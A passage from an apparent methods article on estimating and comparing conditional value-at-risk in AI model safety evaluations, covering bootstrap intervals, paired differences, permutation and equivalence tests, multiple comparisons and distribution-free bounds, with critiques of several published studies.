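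The two-stage scheme produces intervals that are too wide because it counts the randomness within inputs twice. The five observed runs for each input already differ from that input's long-run average by chance, and resampling them adds further random variation.

These results concern an average. Two-stage resampling can distort a tail estimate more, because it shifts the centre of the bootstrap distribution. In the earlier example, prompt means and outputs both vary normally with variance 1, and each prompt has five outputs. The CVaR of the prompt averages at α = 0.95 is 2.26. Resampling within prompts raises the variance of the averages from 1.2 to about 1.36, so the resampled CVaRs centre on about 2.41. With 5,000 prompts, the percentile interval would run from about 2.33 to 2.49 and exclude the original estimate. The shift also moves the interval further from the CVaR of the true prompt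 means, which is 2.06.

If each prompt's score is its worst output, two-stage resampling has the opposite effect. Five draws with replacement from five outputs miss the worst one 33% of the time, so many prompts get a safer score in the resample than in the data. In both cases the evaluator should compute each prompt's score once, from all its outputs, and resample only the prompts.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* states that its bootstrap intervals combine the uncertainty from a limited number of questions with the variation between a model's repeated responses. Such an interval suits a claim about new questions, but it doesn't show whether more questions or more responses would narrow it.

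Indeed's formula for the interval width helps with that choice. If ρ is the correlation between runs on the same input, using m runs instead of one multiplies the width by √((1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m). In a comparison of two prompt styles on mathematics and biology questions, ρ ranged from about 0 to 0.89 across models. Five runs would therefore cut the width by more than half at the lowest ρ and by about 5% at the highest. For CVaR of pooled generations, the formula holds approximately if ρ is the correlation between the excesses (x − q)⁺. When the same prompts fail every time, extra generations add little precision, so new prompts are a better use of the budget.

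### Upper bounds as a deployment rule

An organisation deciding whether to deploy a model mainly needs to know how bad the tail might plausibly be, so it can use a one-sided upper bound instead of an interval. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a bound in a framework from Scale AI for approving AI agents for specific business tasks. The framework evaluates an agent together with an oversight policy, which sets out when a person reviews the agent's work. It searches for the cheapest policy that reaches a required success rate, and it can add a limit on CVaR when some failures are much worse than others.

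The CVaR test works as follows:

1. Before looking at the held-out cases, fix the policy, the loss assigned to each outcome, the tail level, the confidence level and the highest acceptable CVaR.
2. Run the policy on the held-out cases and compute CVaR with the minimum formula.
3. Resample the cases, keeping repeated runs of a case together. If cases come in groups, such as several for one patient or customer, resample the groups.
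4. Take an upper percentile of the resampled CVaRs as the bound, such as the 95th for 95% confidence.
5. Approve the policy on tail risk only if the bound is no higher than the limit.

Chatrath and colleagues also require the evaluator to report how many observations are in the tail. If the bound is too imprecise, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the evaluator may not relax the limit to obtain a pass. When a loss depends on something the test didn't observe, such as whether a human reviewer would have caught an error, the resampling should include uncertainty about that. A bound that assumes a success rate for the reviewer is valid only if the assumption is correct.

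This puts the burden of proof on the agent, which is sensible for severe harms. The percentile bound is the weakest part, because its downward bias makes approval too easy. For condition A at α = 0.90, the 95% upper bound is 0.90, the highest score in the sample. With a limit of 0.95, A would therefore be approved based on two tail scores. With the basic method, the bound would be 1.34 and A would be rejected. Only the "insufficient evidence" verdict can prevent this approval, and Chatrath and colleagues set no minimum tail count for it.

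They have not yet shown how the CVaR test performs in practice. Their case study of 16 agent systems auditing medical records tests success rates, using exact binomial bounds, rather than CVaR. It held out 375 of its 750 cases, so a CVaR test on those would have about 19 cases in the tail at α = 0.95 and fewer than four at α = 0.99.

The case study shows why the final test needs separate data. Choosing a policy on the development cases inflates its measured success rate on those cases. When Chatrath and colleagues chose policies that only just met the target on the development cases, 46% passed on the held-out ones. Requiring policies to beat the target by five percentage points during development raised this to 95%. Choosing among policies by their estimated CVaR would probably cause a similar problem, because low estimates come partly from samples that happened to miss the worst failures.

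## Differences between two conditions

Most evaluations are comparisons, for instance between a new model and the one it would replace. The question "Does the new model have milder worst cases?" can mean two things, and in the 20-prompt example the two meanings lead to opposite answers.

At α = 0.90, the difference of CVaRs, B minus A, is 0.375 − 0.75 = −0.375, so B's worst outputs are much milder than A's. The CVaR of paired differences is the average of the largest tenth of the per-prompt differences, B's score minus A's. The two largest are 0.39 on prompt 1 and 0.34 on prompt 2, which average 0.365, so switching from A to B makes the outputs on some prompts much worse.

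| Quantity at α = 0.90 | Prompts in the tail | Value |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR of B minus CVaR of A | 1 and 2 for B, 19 and 20 for A | −0.375 |
| CVaR of the changes B − A | 1 and 2 | 0.365 |
| CVaR of the changes A − B | 19 and 20 | 0.69 |

The last two rows are both positive because a switch in either direction makes some prompts worse.

Kallus (*Treatment Effect Risk*, 2022) draws the same distinction for policies that affect people, such as a change to job-search counselling. Economists often compare the distributions of outcomes with and without a policy, because they see the policymaker as choosing between distributions. Kallus objects that this can hide harm to individuals, because some people may be worse off under the policy even when the new distribution is better at every quantile.

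The choice between the difference of CVaRs and paired differences depends on whether it matters which prompts go wrong. A regulator who wants to know how harmful a chatbot's worst replies are should use the difference of CVaRs. A company replacing the model behind an existing product may care more about paired differences, since improvements on other prompts don't help a customer whose requests have stopped working.

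*What's the Harm?* (2022) shows that with pass/fail scores, the CVaR of paired differences depends only on the share of cases made worse and the average change. Unless nearly every prompt improves, the CVaR equals the share of prompts that pass under A and fail under B, divided by 1 − α and capped at 1. Reporting that share directly is clearer than reporting the CVaR.

### Chance alone produces regressions

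The CVaR of paired differences can be large even if the two conditions are equally good. Kallus gives an example in which outcomes under both policies follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each person's two outcomes have correlation ρ. The difference of CVaRs is zero, but the worst tenth of individual changes average 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ), which is 2.5 if ρ = 0 and 0.78 if ρ = 0.9.

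Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a policy, so Kallus derives bounds. An evaluator can run both conditions on the same prompt, but the outputs are still randomly sampled. In the earlier normal example, the prompt means and the outputs for each prompt both had a variance of 1. Comparing that model with itself at α = 0.95 gives a CVaR of paired differences of 2.92 with one output per prompt in each run, 1.30 when each run averages five outputs per prompt, and 0.65 when each averages 20.

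A positive CVaR of the changes from A to B is therefore weak evidence that B has made anything worse. As a baseline, the evaluator can run condition A twice and compute the CVaR of the changes between the two runs.

### An inequality between the two quantities

The difference of CVaRs can never exceed the CVaR of paired differences:

CVaR(B) − CVaR(A) ≤ CVaR(B − A).

This follows from subadditivity. B's score on each prompt is A's score plus the change from A to B, so CVaR(B) ≤ CVaR(A) + CVaR(B − A). Subtracting CVaR(A) from both sides gives CVaR(B) − CVaR(A) ≤ CVaR(B − A).

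In the example, the inequality is −0.375 ≤ 0.365. Exchanging A and B gives a lower limit of −0.69, so the two paired CVaRs give lower and upper limits on the difference of CVaRs.

If CVaR(B − A) is negative, B has a lower CVaR than A. B also has a lower mean, since the average of all the changes from A to B can't exceed the average of the worst ones. B's CVaR is lower than A's at every lower tail level too, because including milder changes can't raise the average change.

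This test is demanding because CVaR(B − A) at α = 0.95 can't be negative if B is no better than A on 5% of prompts. On a toxicity benchmark where both models score close to zero on most prompts, hardly any model would pass.

The inequality doesn't hold for quantiles, because they aren't subadditive. In the earlier example of insults and leaks, suppose A produces only the insults and B produces both. The 0.95 quantile of the changes is 0, but the 0.95 quantile of the scores rises from 0 under A to 1 under B.

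### Certifying programs without knowing the optimum

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) uses the inequality in TAILOR, a system in which a language model writes heuristics, programs that make quick, imperfect decisions such as which machine should run a job. A heuristic's cost on a workload is hard to judge alone because some workloads have a high cost under any program. Ideally one would subtract the lowest possible cost for that workload, but computing it is often too slow.

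The inequality avoids the computation. Let H be the cost of the existing heuristic, H′ that of its replacement, and OPT the lowest possible cost. The excess over the optimum changes from H − OPT to H′ − OPT, and the change is H′ − H, in which OPT has cancelled. Therefore

CVaR(H′ − OPT) − CVaR(H − OPT) ≤ CVaR(H′ − H).

If the right side is negative, the replacement has a smaller tail of excess costs, even though nobody has calculated the optimum. TAILOR works in three steps:

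1. Check whether a negative value is possible. If the existing heuristic is already optimal on at least 5% of workloads, no replacement can achieve one at α = 0.95.
2. Have a coding agent write and revise heuristics, using the CVaR of paired differences on training workloads as its feedback.
3. Run the final heuristic on about 28,000 new workloads per benchmark, and certify it if a 99% upper confidence bound on that CVaR is below zero.

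The first step ruled out one benchmark, where the existing heuristic was provably optimal on 35.5% of workloads. Karimi and colleagues ran the search five times on each of the other seven and certified 24 of the 35 resulting heuristics. They certified all five heuristics on three benchmarks, and four, three, two and none on the remaining four. The virtual machine packing benchmark, one of the three where all five were certified, had a finite set of workloads, so they computed its CVaR exactly and needed no confidence bound.

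They also compared different goals for the search. In one task, the heuristic decided which requests to admit to a batch on a graphics processor, and the existing rule was first come, first served. The averages over five runs were:

| Goal of the search | Average improvement | Workloads made worse | Average change in cost on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change | 29.8% | 7.5% | +9.2% |
| 95th percentile of changes | 12.3% | 0.2% | −4.1% |
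| CVaR of changes, α = 0.95 | 12.3% | under 0.01% | −6.0% |

In this case study, protecting against regressions reduced the average gain by more than half. But in two other case studies, the heuristics trained on CVaR had average gains 14% and 66% larger than those trained on the mean.

The inequality can be extremely loose. On small server-placement problems, where Karimi and colleagues could compute the optimum, the existing heuristic's worst 5% of excess costs averaged 2,173. The five replacements reduced that average by 1,685 to 2,157, but the paired CVaRs guaranteed reductions of only 6 to 28. The largest changes and the largest excess costs were on different workloads.

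An evaluator who has both models' scores can compute the difference of CVaRs directly, without the bound. The bound could still help when the scorer makes the same error on a prompt under both conditions, for example by adding 0.2 whenever the prompt mentions religion. That error distorts both CVaRs but cancels in the paired difference, so a negative CVaR(B − A) would show that B's true CVaR is lower than A's.

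### Paired and unpaired resampling

The bootstrap for one condition also gives an interval for the CVaR of paired differences, because the differences form a single list. In the example, the percentile interval is 0.205 to 0.39. It excludes zero, but an interval from comparing A with itself might also exclude zero.

The difference of CVaRs involves two lists. When both conditions were tested on the same prompts, the paired bootstrap keeps each prompt's two scores together:

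1. Draw n prompts with replacement.
2. Compute A's CVaR from its scores on the drawn prompts, and B's from its scores on the same prompts, each with its own cutoff.
3. Subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times and form an interval from the differences.

*Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses this method to compare two ways of compressing audio, and resamples whole recordings when several test items come from the same recording. It also computes a p-value by taking the share of resampled differences at or below zero and the share at or above zero, and doubling the smaller share.

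For the 20-prompt example, the paired interval for B's CVaR minus A's runs from about −0.63 to 0.24, and the p-value is about 0.34. A's estimated CVaR is twice B's, but 20 prompts are too few to establish that B has the milder tail.

When A and B were tested on different prompts, the unpaired bootstrap is the right choice. It draws a separate set of prompts for each condition. If the prompts differ in a known way, such as topic, regression can adjust for the difference. *Inference for Joint Quantile and Expected Shortfall Regression* (2022) describes a 2010 test of this kind for medical treatments and states that the usual form of such tests tends to be unstable in small samples.

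Some evaluators resample the two conditions separately even when both use the same questions. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) does this when comparing two phrasings, because the model's responses to them differ by construction. That isn't a good reason, since a question that is hard in one phrasing is probably hard in the other. Ignoring this correlation usually makes the interval for the difference too wide.

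### When pairing narrows the interval

For an average, pairing helps whenever the two conditions' scores are correlated. For CVaR, only the correlation in the tails counts.

In a large sample, the estimated CVaR of A behaves like a constant plus the average of c_A = (A − q_A)⁺/(1 − α), where q_A is A's quantile. Statisticians call c_A, minus its mean, the influence function, because it measures how much each prompt moves the estimate. With c_B defined in the same way, the variance of the difference of CVaRs is approximately

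[Var(c_A) + Var(c_B) − 2 Cov(c_A, c_B)]/n.

The unpaired formula lacks the covariance term. Since c_A is zero outside A's tail and c_B is zero outside B's, their product is positive only on prompts in both tails. Identical rankings of the harmless 95% of prompts therefore do not narrow the interval.

Suppose both conditions have exponential scores and α = 0.95. On prompts in both tails, suppose also that the size of A's excess tells us nothing about the size of B's:

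| Share of A's tail prompts also in B's tail | Width of paired interval relative to unpaired |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 |
| 5% (expected by chance) | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.72 |

If the excesses also matched, the width would fall further, towards zero. In the 20-prompt example, no prompt is in both tails, so pairing makes the standard error about 1% larger. Evaluators should still resample in pairs whenever the two conditions share prompts, because that gives the correct width in every row of the table.

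### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to health surveys, notes that the difference can also be significant when they do overlap. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists "overlap means no significant difference" among common misreadings.

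Two independent estimates with equal standard errors must be 3.92 standard errors apart before their 95% intervals stop overlapping, but only 2.77 apart for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. In a typical simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 95% intervals from identical populations overlapped 99.5% of the time, so treating non-overlap as evidence of a difference gave a false positive rate of 0.5% instead of the intended 5%. Checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to matching a 5% test.

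Requiring two conditions' confidence intervals not to overlap before calling the conditions different is an even stricter test when the conditions are positively correlated. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), for example, this rule would not show a difference between Grok-4.20 and Qwen3.6-27B, although the interval for their paired difference is well away from zero. Using an interval for the difference avoids this problem.

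### Eleven models compared by CVaR

SHARP, the study of socially sensitive prompts by Abhishek and colleagues, applies the paired bootstrap to all 11 of its models at once. The three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every response for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability, and the analysis uses the logarithmic scale described earlier, called log-risk. Each of 10,000 resamples draws from the 901 prompts once and uses the same drawn prompts for every model. At α = 0.95 the results are:

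| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
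| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Abhishek and colleagues call two models separable if the 95% interval for their difference in CVaR excludes zero. Of the 55 pairs of models, 44 were separable. The ranking was also stable. Changing α from 0.95 to either 0.90 or 0.975 reversed the order of one pair, for a rank correlation of 0.9636. Leaving out one judge reversed at most three pairs.

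The evidence that CVaR adds information beyond the mean is much weaker. Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. But in the table, whenever two models' CVaRs differ twofold, their means differ by a factor of at least 2.8. The mean and CVaR rank the models in the same order except for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose means are almost equal and whose CVaR intervals overlap heavily.

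The paper illustrates the value of CVaR with a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, which supposedly have nearly the same mean but a different order by CVaR. Its own table ranks gpt-oss-120b seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth by both measures, so their order does not change. The interval for the difference between their CVaRs, −0.229 to 1.250, also includes zero.

The paper uses interval overlap to sort models into risk tiers, although its appendix rejects overlap as a test of whether two models differ. The two methods disagree on three pairs, since 44 pairs are separable but only 41 have intervals that don't overlap. Overlap also doesn't produce clear tiers. The intervals for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o don't overlap with each other, but both overlap with the interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear which of the three models share a tier.

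Pairing made little difference to the width of the intervals in this study. Abhishek and colleagues print difference intervals for six pairs of models. These paired intervals range from 11% narrower to 3% wider than intervals made by combining the two models' separate intervals as if the models were independent. This fits the formula for pairing, because the researchers found that the worst responses cluster only mildly on particular prompts, even though the prompt explains 25.8% of the variation in log-risk overall.

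### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the labels "A" and "B" meant nothing. With paired scores it works like this:

1. Compute the difference of CVaRs.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin and swap the two scores if it lands heads.
3. Recompute the difference of CVaRs.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as far from zero as the observed one.

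If the conditions used different prompts, the evaluator instead pools all the scores and randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes.

In the 20-prompt example, the p-value can be calculated by hand. If the scores 0.90 and 0.60 end up in the same group, the CVaRs differ by at least 0.375, because the other group's two highest scores can average at most 0.375. If they end up in different groups, the CVaRs differ by at most 0.35. The p-value is therefore the probability that they end up in the same group, which is exactly 0.5. The only evidence that A has the worse tail is that both severe outputs came from A, and they would come from the same condition half the time by chance.

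The shuffles also provide a baseline for the CVaR of paired differences. About 80% of the shuffles give a value of 0.365 or more, so the regressions on prompts 1 and 2 are unremarkable compared with the large changes on prompts 19 and 20.

Permutation tests are exact even in tiny samples, but their null hypothesis is that the labels make no difference at all, which implies that the whole distributions are equal, not just the CVaRs. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) says that researchers in many fields mistakenly use these tests to check whether parameters are equal, and *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) reports that the tests then fail to control the false-positive rate.

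The error can be large for CVaR. In the earlier elicitability example, one model scores 0.5 on every output, and a second scores 1 on 5% of outputs and 0 on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 0.5 at α = 0.90. The second model's CVaR estimate varies a lot between samples, but 0.5s fill most of the tail of the pooled scores, so the shuffled differences vary only about half as much as the real ones. With large samples of equal size, a permutation test at the 5% level would wrongly declare the CVaRs different about 32% of the time.

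The remedy in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) is to divide the difference by its estimated standard error, recomputed in every shuffle. The test remains exact when the distributions are equal, and in large samples it also has the right error rate when only the parameters are equal. This holds for estimators that behave like averages in large samples, as CVaR does when its quantile is unique. The test is still unreliable when each tail has only two scores, because the standard errors can't be estimated well.

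A significant result from the unadjusted test still shows that the conditions differ in some way. For a claim specifically about CVaR, the evaluator should use the adjusted test or the bootstrap interval.

### Showing that two conditions are equivalent

A difference that isn't significant may be small, or it may be large and the test too imprecise to detect it. Abhishek and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that models in the same tier may be treated as interchangeable. The interval for the difference between the two Llama models runs from −1.36 to 2.44, so Llama 3.1 405B could have a much worse tail.

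An equivalence test requires positive evidence of similarity. Before seeing the results, the evaluator sets a margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The conditions count as equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests, each at 5%. Abhishek and colleagues print six 95% intervals for differences between models they single out as hard to tell apart, yet none would fit inside a margin of 0.7.

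Gringras (2026) applied such tests to average safety rates in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of whether six models behave less safely inside a scaffold. A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work, for instance by letting it use tools or by splitting a task into parts. The study used 60,112 scored responses and a margin of two percentage points, fixed in advance. One scaffold lowered the safety rate by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but also equivalent to no change within the margin. With that much data, a test can detect effects too small to matter, and reporting both results makes this clear.

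A pooled average can also hide opposite changes. Another scaffold lowered the overall safety rate by 7.3 points. But on questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, it lowered the rate by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4.

Showing that two conditions are equivalent takes more data for CVaR than for the mean. If scores in both conditions follow the same exponential distribution and the margin is 5% of the measure's true value, an evaluator needs about 6,900 independent prompts per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence in the mean, and about 16,700 for CVaR at α = 0.95. Two of Zhou's six pairs of models passed the equivalence test for the mean but failed it for CVaR, even with 30,000 prompts per model and a wider margin for CVaR.

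The margin needs a justification in terms of harm, and it depends on the scale of the scores. A margin of 0.05 has some meaning if the scores are probabilities of harm, but few readers could say whether a difference of 0.5 matters on a logarithmic scale.

### Many comparisons

Eleven models make 55 pairs. If all the models were identical and each comparison had a 5% false positive rate, an evaluator would expect 2.75 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Holm's method has the same guarantee and finds at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/55, the next with 0.05/54, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

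Abhishek and colleagues applied Holm's method to a separate set of tests on the prompt-by-prompt differences in log-risk, and 48 of 55 pairs remained significant. They did not correct the 55 comparisons of CVaR. A rough calculation from the published intervals, which treats the errors as normal and the models as independent, reproduces the 44 pairs that are separable without a correction. In the same calculation, Holm's method reduces these to about 36. The lost pairs include both comparisons of DeepSeek Chat with the Llama models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 remains separable from all ten others.

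When all models share the same resampled prompts, the bootstrap offers a less conservative correction. In each resample, the evaluator divides the error in every pairwise difference by that difference's standard error and keeps the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 in all 55 intervals. This accounts for the overlap between comparisons, since chance error in one model's score affects all ten of its pairs. It also needs fewer resamples than a Bonferroni correction, because with 55 comparisons and 10,000 resamples, each end of a Bonferroni interval would depend on only the four or five most extreme resampled differences.

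False certificates also become more likely as more heuristics are tested, because the 99% confidence that Karimi and colleagues report applies to each heuristic separately. They tested 30 of their 35 heuristics on samples, so if none of those 30 had been a real improvement, they could have expected up to 0.3 false certificates. That is few compared with the 19 certificates they issued for these heuristics, but the errors would matter to someone who tested hundreds of candidates and kept whichever passed.

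The same problem arises when choosing the best of many candidates, even without a formal test. In *Why Risk Matters for Protein Binder Design*, Cotet and Krawczuk (2025) compared 72 machine-learning methods for choosing which protein variants to test in a laboratory. They simulated each method 20 times per dataset and ranked the methods by their average result and by the worst 10% of runs (only two runs). A simple bootstrap suggested that choosing by the worst runs could save up to $16,000, but they found no significant benefit with more rigorous tests and concluded that many more runs were needed.

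An evaluator can avoid most corrections by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new model against the current one. If every model has to be compared with the current one, 11 models require 10 comparisons, instead of the 55 needed to compare every pair. Bonferroni intervals are about 43% wider than uncorrected ones for 10 comparisons and 69% wider for 55.

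## Small samples and intervals with guarantees

When the tail holds only a few scores, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval can contain the true CVaR far less than 95% of the time. Other bounds have guaranteed coverage for any distribution of scores, but they need many prompts to be tight enough to be useful.

### The highest score as a ceiling

Percentile and BCa intervals can't extend above the highest observed score, so they miss whenever the true CVaR is higher than that score. For exponential scores, the chance of this is easy to calculate. CVaR lies 1 above the quantile, and a share 1/e of the tail (37%) scores higher than CVaR. A random output therefore scores above CVaR with probability (1 − α)/e, and the chance that none of n outputs does is

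(1 − (1 − α)/e)ⁿ ≈ e^(−k/e),

where k is the tail count. At α = 0.95 this chance is 69% with 20 prompts and 16% with 100, so coverage can't be higher than 31% and 84%. With 20 prompts, the percentile interval runs from the fourth-highest score to the highest, and its exact coverage is also 31%.

The approximation gives 16% for 5 tail scores, 2.5% for 10 and 0.06% for 20. A two-sided 95% interval should miss on the high side only 2.5% of the time, so with 10 tail scores the ceiling alone causes as many of these misses as the interval is allowed.

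Model scores can be much worse than this, because often only a small part of the tail scores higher than CVaR. If that part is a share s of the tail, the chance that the sample misses it is about e^(−ks). Suppose 0.5% of a model's outputs score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. At α = 0.95 the true CVaR is 0.135, and only a tenth of the tail scores above it. The number of severe outputs in each resample follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact coverage of the percentile interval:

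| Prompts | Tail count | Highest score below CVaR: exponential scores | Highest score below CVaR: 0.9 or 0.05 | Coverage of 95% percentile interval: 0.9 or 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 16% | 61% | 39% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.5% | 37% | 63% |
| 400 | 20 | 0.06% | 13% | 86% |

Nearly all the misses come from samples without a severe output. Every score in such a sample is 0.05, so every resample has a CVaR of 0.05 and the interval has zero width. Changing the type of bootstrap interval can't help. An evaluator could easily mistake such an interval for a precise result.

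### Coverage in a simulation study

*A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* measured coverage for simulated financial returns whose volatility changes over time. Each setting had 2,000 simulated series, with 2,000 resamples for each, and the intervals were meant to have 90% coverage. The ranges below cover three types of interval and two patterns of volatility, for returns with moderately heavy tails:

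| Tail | Returns | Tail count | Coverage | True value above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 500 | 25 | 83–86% | 12% |
| Worst 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 88–89% | 8–9% |
| Worst 5% | 5,000 | 250 | 89–90% | 6–7% |
| Worst 1% | 500 | 5 | 71–75% | 22–28% |
| Worst 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 79–82% | 16–19% |
| Worst 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 87–88% | 9–10% |

Coverage depends mostly on the number of returns in the tail. It is nearly the same for 1,000 returns at the 5% level as for 5,000 at the 1% level, since both leave 50 returns in the tail. Most intervals that miss the true value understate the risk. With normally distributed shocks, which have lighter tails, coverage at the 5% level with 500 returns was slightly better, at 86–88%.

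No type of interval was consistently best. With five returns in the tail, the true value was above the percentile interval 28% of the time and above the basic interval 22% of the time, probably because the basic interval can extend past the worst observed return. With 25 in the tail, the percentile interval had slightly higher coverage than the basic one. The percentile interval's advantage for quantiles, reported in the companion study, therefore doesn't carry over to tail averages.

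These figures are only a rough guide to model evaluations. The simulated returns are unbounded, and part of the error comes from estimating their volatility, which an evaluator with independent prompts doesn't need to do. But model scores can be far more skewed than these returns. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.05, a 95% interval had 86% coverage even with 20 scores in the tail.

### Thirty runs and a 10th percentile

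Small samples are common when each observation is a long run by AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers that all used the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety score was the share of 28 sepsis patients in the test set whom the program caught, so the worst runs were those with the lowest scores.

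Srinivasan and colleagues ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. They reported the mean and the 10th percentile of the safety scores, with BCa intervals for the percentile from 10,000 resamples. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the basic team scored on average 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification. They found that the 10th percentile followed much the same pattern as the mean, and they called it reassuring that the remedy held up in the worst runs.

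With 30 runs, the estimated 10th percentile is the third-lowest score, and the estimated CVaR for the worst tenth averages only the three lowest scores. The number of runs that fall below the true 10th percentile follows a binomial distribution, so if no scores tie, the range from the lowest score to the eighth-lowest contains the true 10th percentile 95% of the time. That range extends beyond the worst quarter of the runs. The chance that all 30 runs score above the true 10th percentile is 4.2%, and getting it below 2.5% takes 36 runs. Even if none of the 30 runs is catastrophic, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate of catastrophic runs is 9.5%.

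Thirty runs are enough to detect an average drop of 59 points, but they are weak evidence that a remedy has fixed the worst runs. The test for success makes this problem worse. Srinivasan and colleagues check whether a team's score falls inside a "reference band" of single-agent results, which they extend to the ends of those results' confidence intervals. Noisier single-agent data therefore widen the band and make it easier for a team's score to fall inside it.

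BCa is also a doubtful choice for a percentile, because its acceleration term is calculated by leaving out one run at a time. Leaving out any of the three lowest runs moves the 10th percentile up to the fourth-lowest score, and leaving out any other run doesn't change it. The recomputed percentiles therefore take only two values, and the acceleration is −0.081 whatever the scores are, unless the third- and fourth-lowest scores tie, which makes it zero divided by zero. Ties are likely in the sepsis task, because a score based on 28 patients can take only 29 values.

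The theory behind BCa's accuracy assumes a statistic that changes smoothly with the data, which a percentile does not. With 30 untied runs, the plain percentile interval runs from the lowest run to the seventh-lowest and has 93% coverage. The BCa interval runs from the lowest run to the fifth-, sixth- or seventh-lowest, depending on how the software counts resampled percentiles equal to the original one. Its coverage is then 78%, 88% or 93%. (These figures use the definition that returns an observed score. Software that interpolates between scores will give somewhat different ones.)

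### A bound for any distribution

If scores can't exceed 1, it is possible to put an upper bound on CVaR without assuming anything else about their distribution. The bound uses an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956, whose best constant Massart found in 1990. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample's share of scores at or below x is higher than the population's share by at most

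ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

for every x at once. The bound on CVaR follows in three steps:

1. Look for the worst population that the inequality allows. It is the sample with the lowest fraction ε of its scores moved up to 1.
2. Find the tail of that population. It contains a fraction ε of outputs at 1, plus the worst 1 − α − ε of the sample.
3. Average this tail:

upper bound = [ε + (1 − α − ε) × (sample CVaR at level α + ε)]/(1 − α).

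If ε is 1 − α or more, the imagined scores of 1 fill the whole tail and the bound is 1, the highest possible score. The bound is therefore informative only if n is larger than ln(1/δ)/(2(1 − α)²), which is about 600 prompts for 95% confidence and α = 0.95. Even above that size, it is loose. With 1,000 prompts that all score 0, the bound is 0.77, and lowering it to 0.10 would take about 60,000 prompts that all score 0.

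The upper limit on scores matters because the bound assigns it to everything the sample might have missed. Karimi and colleagues used the same bound to certify programs in TAILOR, with the largest possible cost increase in place of 1. Some of their programs compare their own solution with the existing program's and return the better one, so their largest possible increase is zero. Two server-placement programs lacked this check, and their limit was 134,000. The upper bounds for the server-placement benchmark ranged from −0.2% to +372% of the existing program's average cost.

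### Tighter bounds

The first bounds of this kind came from Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, Brown's upper bound is

estimated CVaR + √(5 ln(3/δ)/k).

The error depends on n and α only through the tail count k. In 2010 Wang and Gao improved the matching lower bound, which an evaluator needs to show that a model's tail is bad.

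In 2019, Thomas and Learned-Miller published the bound based on the 1956 inequality. It doesn't need continuous scores, so it also covers judges that give only a few possible grades. Thomas and Learned-Miller stated that this upper bound doesn't depend on the scores' upper limit. Thomas (2020) corrects this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, explaining that the bound doesn't depend on the lower limit.

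The 2019 upper bound isn't always tighter than Brown's, as the 2019 paper acknowledged, although *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes the 2019 bounds as tighter. With 10,000 prompts that score close to zero, the 2019 upper bound is tighter at α = 0.90 (0.12 versus Brown's 0.14) but looser at α = 0.99 (1 versus 0.45).

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) improves on Brown when the tail is mild. With L = ln(1/δ), it proves that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

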